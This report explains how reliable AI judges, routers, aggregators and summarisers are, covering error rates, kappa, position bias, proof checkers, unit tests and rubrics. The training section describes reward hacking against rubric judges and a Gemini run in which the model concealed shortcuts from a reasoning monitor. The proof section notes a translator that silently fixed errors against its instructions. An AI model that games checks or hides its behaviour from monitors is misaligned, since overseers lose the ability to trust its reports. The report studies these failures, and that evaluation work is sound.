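# How reliable are AI systems that grade, route, combine or summarise the outputs of other AI models?

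## What these systems do and how they can mislead

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, produces text such as answers, programs and research reports. Increasingly, a second automated system grades that text, chooses which model writes it, merges it with the output of other models, or shortens it before anyone relies on it. Each of these steps can change what the reader believes, often without any sign of this in the result.

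### Four kinds of system

A *judge* is a language model that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Companies use judges to monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes an insurance agent that looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether a treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. A judge gives each response a confidence score. Low-confidence cases go to human experts, who also see a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

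A judge that decides whether an answer is correct acts as a *verifier*, the general name for any automated check of correctness. Other verifiers include test suites, answer keys, proof checkers and models trained for the purpose. Code is comparatively easy to check because a computer can run it against tests. Most of the agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* had no such quick check. The insurance team learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals, which helps explain why a team would settle for using a model as the judge.

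A *router* decides which of several models will answer a request. The programming assistant GitHub Copilot, for example, has an automatic mode that chooses among OpenAI and Anthropic models according to the complexity of the request and which models are available (GitHub, *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users*, 2026). Routers are used mostly to save money, by sending easy questions to small models and keeping powerful ones for hard questions that a small model may fail to answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) also surveys a related design called a cascade, which tries a small model first, uses an automated estimate much like a judge to assess the reply, and moves up to a larger model only if the reply seems inadequate.

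An *aggregator* combines several models' outputs into one answer, verdict or summary. Microsoft offers one called Model Council, an early-access feature of its Copilot research assistant. It puts the same question to a GPT model and a Claude model, keeps both reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes that the other doesn't.

A summariser condenses a model's output so that people have less to read. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models can reason at length before they answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, developers who build on these models can display that reasoning only as a summary written by a different model.

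### Too much to read

The reason to automate this work is volume. ChatGPT alone has 1 billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, and no human staff could check more than a small fraction of what it writes for them. Researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, recruited 58 people to compare chatbot answers and got about 3,000 votes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 model judges over five weeks and got about 541,000 verdicts.

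Nine countries and the European Union allow model judges in their joint guidance for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because people cannot always review everything at scale. The guidance requires evaluators to compare the judges' verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample. Human review remains common in practice. Among 31 practitioners with deployed agents who answered the survey in *Measuring Agents in Production*, 52% used a model as judge and 74% had humans check outputs, with many doing both.

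### What the user cannot see

"Opaque" here means that the user of one of these layers sees a score, an answer or a summary, but not which model produced it, what evidence that model read, or what decided the verdict. The term is often used more broadly, to mean that nobody understands the inside of a neural network. Someone could know everything hidden from the user here without understanding how the network works internally.

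Users may not know which model answered them. Copilot shows the model's name only when the user hovers over the reply, and GitHub warns that the set of models behind the automatic mode will change over time. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described a test in which ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages in a sensitive or emotional conversation. Passing a request from the model the user asked for to another one is known as a *fallback*. Turley said in the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but this helps only users who already suspect a switch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported that after the launch of GPT-5, some users suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. They probably could not have confirmed or ruled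 this out from the answers alone.

A summary can also hide the evidence needed to check it. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's reasoning, but developers cannot check this because no setting returns the raw reasoning. Model Council shows both full reports beside its summary, so readers can compare them.

The reason for a judge's verdict is the hardest thing to establish, partly because judges write explanations that appear to provide it. Zheng and colleagues counted these explanations among the advantages of AI judges, but their paper also includes a misleading one. GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from Vicuna, an openly available model. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and superior. When the researchers changed only the order, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer instead, which showed that the order had decided the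 verdict even though GPT-4 had cited detail. This tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, is called *position bias*.

### One hundred graded answers

A small example can define the measures that matter. Suppose a model has answered 100 questions, and careful human graders have marked 60 answers correct and 40 incorrect. A sample with trusted labels like these is called a *gold set*. A judge then passes or fails each answer without access to the labels.

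| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Incorrect answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 54 of 60, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 28 of 40, or 70%. The *pass rate* is the share of all answers that it passes, here 66%. People usually publish the pass rate, which in this case is six points too high because only 60% of the answers are correct.

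The judge agrees with the human graders on 82 answers out of 100, but agreement alone is a poor guide to a judge's reliability. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the graders on 60 of these, even though its grades would carry no information. It would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, and it would give every model a perfect score.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these same error rates to show where the distortion comes from. Correct answers that pass and incorrect answers that slip through both feed the pass rate:

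pass rate = sensitivity × share correct + (1 − specificity) × share incorrect

With the numbers in the table, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. This result doesn't depend on the number of answers graded, so grading more of them cannot bring it back to 0.60.

### Why more grading does not help

*Random error* pushes a result up on one occasion and down on another. The 100 questions might happen to be a little easy, or the judge might rule either way on a borderline answer. With 100 answers, random error gives the 66% a margin of about nine points either side (the usual 95% interval). With 10,000 answers, the margin falls to about one point.

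*Systematic error* shifts results in the same direction each time, so grading more answers doesn't remove it. The judge in the table passes twelve bad answers and rejects six good ones, which raises the pass rate from the true 60% to 66%. On 10,000 similar answers, it would pass about 1,200 bad ones and reject about 600 good ones, and the pass rate would still be 66%. But the range of uncertainty would narrow from 57%–75% to 65%–67%, which would give more confidence in the result even though the range no longer includes the true figure.

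False passes and false fails sometimes cancel out. For this judge, that happens when exactly 75% of a model's answers are correct. Its scores are too high for models below that level and too low for models above it. A model with 60% of its answers correct would score 66%, and one with 90% correct would score 84%, so the measured gap between them would be 18 points instead of 30.

Even a judge with no particular leaning can produce a systematic error in a model's total score. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, purely by chance, on good and bad answers alike, a model with 90% correct answers would score 82%, because the judge would wrongly reject 9% of all its answers and wrongly accept only 1%.

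A biased judge can still put two models in the right order if it does better than chance and makes mistakes at the same rates for both. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case where the second condition failed. The judge's task was to count false claims made by a team of AI agents. It counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. These miscounts were more common in some of the conditions being compared than in others, so they biased the comparison. The same problem appeared in the labels of three capable judges under the same scoring rule, so a better model would not have fixed it.

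### Reliable is not the same as valid

In everyday speech, a reliable judge is one people can trust. Measurement specialists separate that trust into *reliability*, which means giving the same verdict again on the same material, and *validity*, which means giving the right verdict and so requires measuring what the judge was meant to measure.

Reliability can be a misleading substitute for accuracy, though a tempting one because testing it takes only a second run and no gold set. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency with itself on repeated runs. It was also the most position-biased of their 21 judges. When they showed each pair of answers in both orders, the share of wins for the first-placed answer was 19 points away from an even split. A judge that favours a position tends to do so on every run, which raises its consistency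 score.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, split validity into two requirements. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and change it when a small edit does. A judge that misses much of what matters can easily do well on the first requirement. Judges that scored 0.945 on it scored only 0.319 on the second.

### How judging by model became normal

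Before language-model judges, automatic grading needed questions with short, checkable answers. For open-ended writing, developers could pay people to grade answers or measure how closely an answer's wording resembled a reference answer, which works poorly when many different answers are good.

Zheng and colleagues had tried using GPT-4 in place of human graders in an earlier blog post, and others were trying similar things. In June 2023, Zheng's group published the first systematic study of the approach. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better reply.

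The main result was that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. On MT-Bench, agreement was 85% between GPT-4 and people, and 81% between people. The use of models as judges spread quickly afterwards, and Norman and colleagues trace the whole practice to this paper.

The 80% figure dates from 2023 and excludes ties. When the researchers counted ties, and treated a verdict that flipped with the order of the answers as a tie, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where guessing would give 33%. Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models, rising from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was much better. Developers who want to know whether a new version beats the last one are usually comparing close models, where agreement is lowest. The human votes also recorded which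 answer people preferred, not whether it was correct.

Later tests give further reason to discount the 85% agreement on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues calculate that it corresponds to about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives 1 for a perfect match. Chen and colleagues examined the human votes and found that fixed rules using only the surface form of the two answers reproduced 67.4% of them. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an answer.

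### The order of the work

Building or relying on one of these layers involves a series of decisions that depend on each other. The choice of check comes first, because a test suite or an answer key may make a judge unnecessary. If a judge is still needed, the next steps are to compare its verdicts with a gold set and then to test whether things other than quality can sway it. The error rates from those tests make it possible to correct a published score. Adding more judges makes sense only after that, because judges that make the same mistakes add little.

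Evaluators need to check whether a router chooses well and which model produced each answer. They also need to check summaries against the outputs being summarised. Human reviewers then spend their limited time on the errors that automated checks are likely to miss. How much trust the system deserves depends on what these checks and reviews find.

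## Choosing what does the checking: tests, answer keys, rubrics or a model's opinion

Automated checks range from programs that verify every step of a proof to models that give an opinion of an essay. A mechanical check applies the same rule every time, but the rule usually covers only part of what the user wants. Models can assess almost anything, but they are wrong more often. The choice depends partly on whether accepting bad work would be worse for the user than rejecting good work.

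### Proof checkers

A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, is widely used for this. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, which checks that the proof establishes the theorem. A proof that passes is correct, but Lean rejects any proof with a gap, even one that any expert could fill.

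Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means the same as the English one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (Roughly, a continuous curve over a closed, bounded range has a highest point.) Lean will compile a version that omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. That version is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. This error is fairly harmless, since any attempt to prove the false version will fail.

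A translation error that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the translation reads "for every point, some point is at least as high" instead of "some point is at least as high as every point". The first statement is trivial, because every point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a reader who saw only the English would think the model had proved the real theorem. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found some drift in meaning in 19% of the formal statements that a leading translation system produced.

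Translation can also fix the mistake that the check should catch. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer allowed them to be multiplied. A faithful translation would not compile, so the system kept editing until the code compiled, and in doing so fixed the student's error. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

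Someone therefore has to compare the two statements. *AIProver* (2026) has a model go through the English clause by clause, find the part of the formal statement that expresses each clause, and then look for anything in the formal statement that has no basis in the English. A mathematician can do the same, usually much faster than reading the proof. Benchmarks need this check too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) looks for defects in Lean problem sets, including problems that are false as stated and formal versions whose answer contradicts the written solution.

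### Unit tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It shows only how the code behaves on that input, so code that passes may still fail on other inputs or be unacceptable to other programmers.

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much the choice of checker matters. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a code change to resolve each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes are merged into a project. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they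 would merge each change or ask for more work, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so that a model with a raw merge rate of 34% would score 50%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the automated scores and the lower merge rates from 35 percentage points to 24. Maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

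Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's standards, but others broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The tests erred mostly by passing bad changes. When maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a good change for only one issue. That sample is small, though, and OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks have found tests that reject correct solutions.

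METR does not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent submitted its work only once, whereas a human developer would normally revise it after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could also fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and newer models may do better. METR also found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year, but this difference shrank to well within the margin of error when the analysis included only the best model of each period. The evidence for the size of the gap is much stronger. A benchmark score of 60% does not mean that a project could use the agent's work on 60% of its issues.

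### Answer keys

When a question has one short correct answer, a program can compare the model's answer with a key. The program checks only the final answer, so it passes correct answers reached by luck or faulty reasoning. If the comparison is too literal, it also fails correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "one half" where the key has 0.5. Developers often use a judge model for the comparison instead, which handles different wordings but adds the judge's own mistakes.

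Giving a judge the answer key does not always help. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave judges a correct reference answer and measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. On factual questions with a single answer, the judge scored 0.919 with the reference, compared with 0.852 with the source text behind the answer. On news summaries, the judge scored 0.552 with a correct reference summary, no better than the 0.565 it scored with only the summary under review.

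Giving the judge the original article increased its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors, but adding the reference summary wiped out 82% of this gain. Two good summaries of the same article can mention different facts, so a difference from the reference is not evidence of an error.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria by which a judge scores an output. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to name a drug's main side effects and say when the patient should see a doctor. Using a rubric replaces one vague question with several narrower ones and shows where an answer lost points. But the score doesn't reflect any quality that the criteria leave out.

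Judges also misapply the criteria that a rubric does include. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent low-cost judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with human labels. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, the judges matched the human label 70% to 80% of the time.

The three judges did much worse on graded scales. For essays by people learning English, they chose the same level as the human label only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues 51% of the time. On a set of chatbot replies, always guessing the same level would have been right 60% of the time, more often than any of the judges. The judges scored lower than people on average in six of the seven collections with graded scales. Different instructions may explain part of this, because the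 judges used rubrics the researchers had rewritten, while the human raters used each benchmark's originals.

Weak judges tend to be too generous on yes-or-no criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked a criterion as met in 20% of its verdicts and as unmet in 4%. For GPT-5, the figures were 4% and 3%. Although the panel consists of models, its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

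Judges gave undeserved credit in three ways, each accounting for about a third of cases. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, answers that only implied the required claim, and answers that made a related claim instead. Splitting compound criteria into single claims should prevent much of the first kind of error.

### A model's opinion

A developer without a test, answer key or rubric can ask a judge model whether the work is good. This is the most flexible check, but the direction of its errors depends heavily on how the developer asks, apart from any favouritism towards particular models.

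*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirements. They rejected many correct programs. On HumanEval, one of the three task collections, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked for only a yes or no, and over 70% when it also had to explain any fault and supply a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 36% with the same change. Both models passed very few buggy programs, so the longer prompt added many false alarms and little protection against bugs.

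Asking a model for a fix seems to push it towards finding something to fix. In nearly half of the 4,190 false rejections, the models claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example of it failing. In another 14%, they invented a requirement. The five models are now old, and newer ones may do this less, but developers should test for it before letting a judge block code.

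Jin and Chen also tried running both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overruling the model's rejection if the original passed. This cut the average false rejection rate on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, though the number of buggy programs accepted rose slightly in most cases. The method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which the model did not have when it first judged the programs. The result is therefore mainly evidence that developers should run the code whenever they can.

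### The evidence a judge needs

A judge cannot detect that an answer contradicts a document it wasn't given. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. A judge given only this reply flagged no errors in three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the judge identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

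The same thing happened in a larger test using claims already labelled as right or wrong. Without the source, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy, barely better than guessing. With the source, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Having the source added about twenty percentage points, while the judges differed from each other by only about two, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Most developers would therefore gain more from giving the judge the right documents than from paying for a stronger judge.

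Missing evidence can also cause false alarms. On another set of factual questions, a judge given the question and the answer but no source flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with 15% when it also had the source. The question may have led the judge to its own answer, which it then used as the answer key.

A judge model can find most errors without seeing the whole source. When Kumar and colleagues showed it only the sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with the full text, but raised about a tenth more false alarms. Compared with giving the judge no document, giving it the wrong one raised false alarms by about two-thirds and did not really improve error detection. Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite them for each error it reported cut false alarms by about a seventh, with almost no drawback.

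"Source" here means whatever the output had to be consistent with. For a customer-service agent, that includes the company's policy, the developer's hidden instructions and the results of any database searches. The usual judge templates have no place for these.

### When a system acts on the judge's feedback

Many systems send a judge's criticisms back to the model and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task, scoring the results automatically instead of with a judge. One was IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some models received only an instruction to revise, without feedback.

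| After one round of revision | Instructions: requirements met | Factual questions: correct | Arithmetic: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the evidence | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from a judge with the evidence | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Error-free feedback from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction-following tasks, feedback from the uninformed judge was worse than no feedback. With it, models fixed 90 requirements but broke 331 that they had already met. Models told to revise without feedback fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported more than half of the 331 as unmet, and the rest broke as side effects of other edits. In a smaller run, the share of requirements met kept falling over three rounds, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

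This was a harsh test, because the judge didn't see the instruction. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as happens when these are in a developer's hidden instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the uninformed judge did about as much harm as just telling the model to revise, and on arithmetic its effect was within the margin of error.

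On IFEval, the informed judge was hardly better than a plain instruction to revise, and it didn't help on arithmetic. However, a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced gains on all three tasks when it had the evidence. The share of a judge's complaints that are correct seems to matter most. A judge that finds every error but also raises many false alarms may be useful to a human reviewer, who can ignore the false alarms, but may be harmful in an automatic loop.

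### Training a model against the check

Developers also use checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, including those the verifier scores highly by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a point for safety to any answer that ends with a stock disclaimer. If few answers have one, the error hardly affects the average score. After training, almost every answer might have one. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for scoring well by exploiting the check instead of doing the task properly. Error rates measured before training no longer apply, because the model now writes different answers.

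Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a training judge gives undeserved credit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with a judge model grading its answers against a rubric. At regular intervals, they asked a panel of three stronger judges whether the model deserved the credit it had just begun to receive on particular criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

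On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, even though its score from the training judge kept rising.

A stronger judge cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. In the same research, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for mentioning something. The model learned to write longer answers full of claims, which the judges without the rubric found less accurate and less concise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns high scores less reliably. This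 makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add missing criteria.

Training can also make a check that reads a model's reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

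Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. This was one small run, not part of any released model, but in a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who train a model against any check need a second check that is not used in training.

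### Which check for which task

A sensible default is to use the most mechanical check available for each part of the task, and to use a model only for the parts that can't be checked that way. For example, tests can establish whether a code change works, while a model judge or a maintainer assesses whether it is readable.

| Task | Recommended check | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | Proof checker, plus a clause-by-clause comparison of the formal and English statements | Passes a valid proof of the wrong statement |
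| Code with tests | Run the tests, then have maintainers review a sample of what passes | Passes code that maintainers would reject |
| Code without tests | Write tests if possible; otherwise ask a judge for a failing example, and run it | A judge rejects correct code |
| Question with one short answer | Answer key, with a judge only for differences in wording | Passes lucky guesses; fails unusual phrasings |
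| Answer or summary based on documents | Judge that sees the relevant passages and cites one for each complaint | Misses contradictions, and raises false alarms, if the passages are missing or wrong |
| Long expert answer | Rubric with one claim per criterion, including criteria for false or irrelevant content | Credits partial or padded answers; scores too low on graded scales |
| Open-ended writing | Judge's opinion, compared with human ratings on a sample | Either direction, depending on the prompt |
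| Training a model on any of these | The strongest affordable verifier, plus a separate check kept out of training | Scores rise while quality stalls or falls |

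## Testing a judge against human labels

A developer who has chosen a judge has to find out how often it is wrong on the outputs it will grade. This takes a gold set, which is a sample of those outputs labelled by people. The developer then measures how well the judge agrees with the human labels, whether it gives the same verdict when it grades the same output twice and, if it compares pairs of answers, whether its verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped.

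### Building the gold set

The sample should be random, so that it includes the incomplete and awkward cases that people tend to leave out when they pick examples by hand. Its usefulness depends largely on how many bad outputs it contains. The judge in the hundred-answer example marked 28 of the 40 incorrect answers as wrong, or 70%, but with only 40 such answers, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 82%. Narrowing that range to about five points either side would take about 320 incorrect answers. If only one output in 20 is bad, a random sample would need about 6,400 labels to include that many.

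Developers can add known failures, such as outputs that customers complained about. They should keep these separate from the random sample, because only that sample shows how common failures are.

Another option is to plant errors. A language model rewrites an output so that it breaks the rubric, and a good judge should then change its verdict. RAND, a non-profit research institute, released a free tool for this in February 2026. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four judges in *Judge Reliability Harness*. In 16 records of AI agents at work, three judges each caught the planted violation 14 times and Claude Opus 4.5 caught it 11 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A human reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 rewritten records, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered.

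At least two people should label each output, without seeing each other's labels, the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote it. With only one labeller, there is no way to measure how much people disagree about the task. The verdict should be hidden because people defer to it. When graders disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. If labellers saw the judge's verdict, the test would partly compare the judge with itself.

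Most developers will rewrite the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes. They should use one part of the gold set for this and keep the rest for a final test, since instructions tuned to particular examples will look better on those examples than on new ones.

### Cohen's kappa

Because raw agreement can be high by chance alone, developers should also calculate Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

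Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts at random. In the hundred-answer example, people passed 60% of the answers and the judge passed 66%. By chance, both would pass 0.60 × 0.66 = 39.6% of the answers and both would fail 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6%, so they would agree on 53.2%. They agreed on 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.532) ÷ (1 − 0.532), or about 0.62. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of zero.

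Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google now recommends chance-corrected measures of this kind to developers.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If the same judge, with the same error rates, graded a model that was right 95% of the time, raw agreement would rise from 82% to 89%, but kappa would fall from 0.62 to 0.34. In extreme cases, readers can learn very little from kappa. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked whether AI-written legal assessments contained each required step. The students agreed 97% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.14, because almost every step was present, which made chance agreement very high.

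Kappas are comparable only if they come from similar material, so there is no single kappa cut-off for a good judge. Anyone publishing a kappa should also publish the four counts behind it, so that readers can calculate how often the judge passes right answers and how often it fails wrong ones.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of judges so far, which covered 21 models from nine companies. They used three public benchmarks, each containing pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled.

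| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 0.376 (GPT-5.4-mini) | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer the benchmark marks as better | 0.616 (Qwen 3 8B) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

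MT-Bench barely distinguishes stronger judges from weaker ones. Three successive OpenAI models spanning two years, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on it, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. MT-Bench's labels are people's preferences, which are partly a matter of taste when both answers are decent, and a more capable judge can't predict taste much better than a weaker one.

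The order of the judges also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. A developer who picked Llama for its MT-Bench result and then used it to check answers in mathematics or coding might get something like the 66% agreement it had on JudgeBench, where a coin flip gives 50%. This is the main argument for testing judges on a gold set of one's own and using published rankings, at most, to draw up a shortlist.

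These results are limited because all three benchmarks are in English and every judge had the same instructions. Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many of the newer models normally do before answering, and the judges might have scored differently with reasoning on. The test does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### How much of the gap comes from ties

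The study's headline finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was 0.849. If chance agreement is about one third, the figure they use for three possible verdicts, its kappa should be (0.849 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333), or about 0.77, but they report 0.511.

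Ties probably account for the difference. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the human graders called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, since the appendix describes the MT-Bench data as 2,391 pairs with three possible verdicts and doesn't mention removing any. A kappa of 0.511 implies that Gemini agreed with people on about 67% of all the pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties.

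On this reading, about half of Gemini's 34-point gap comes from adding the ties back and half from correcting for chance. The RewardBench results, which have no ties, support this. With raw agreement of 0.956 and chance agreement of 0.5, kappa should be 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898.

Judges are therefore better than the headline figure indicates at picking the winner when people see one, and worse at recognising ties. If ties are excluded from both figures, Gemini's kappa on MT-Bench is roughly 0.70. The same correction applies to the study's conversion of 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.48. Whether to include ties depends on how the judge will be used. A developer comparing two similar versions of a product will see many near-ties, and a judge that keeps picking winners among them will report differences that users wouldn't notice.

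### Swapping the order

A developer can measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so the two answers were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so 24% of the time.

Judges have improved since 2023, though unevenly. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the typical judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers switched positions. GPT-4o-mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed about 4% on MT-Bench and 2% on JudgeBench, so position had almost no effect on the best judges on these benchmarks.

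The share of verdicts that change when the order changes is more informative than the overall lean towards first or second place, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the lean. MiniMax M2.7 changed 18% of its verdicts, even though its wins were only two points away from an even split between first and second place.

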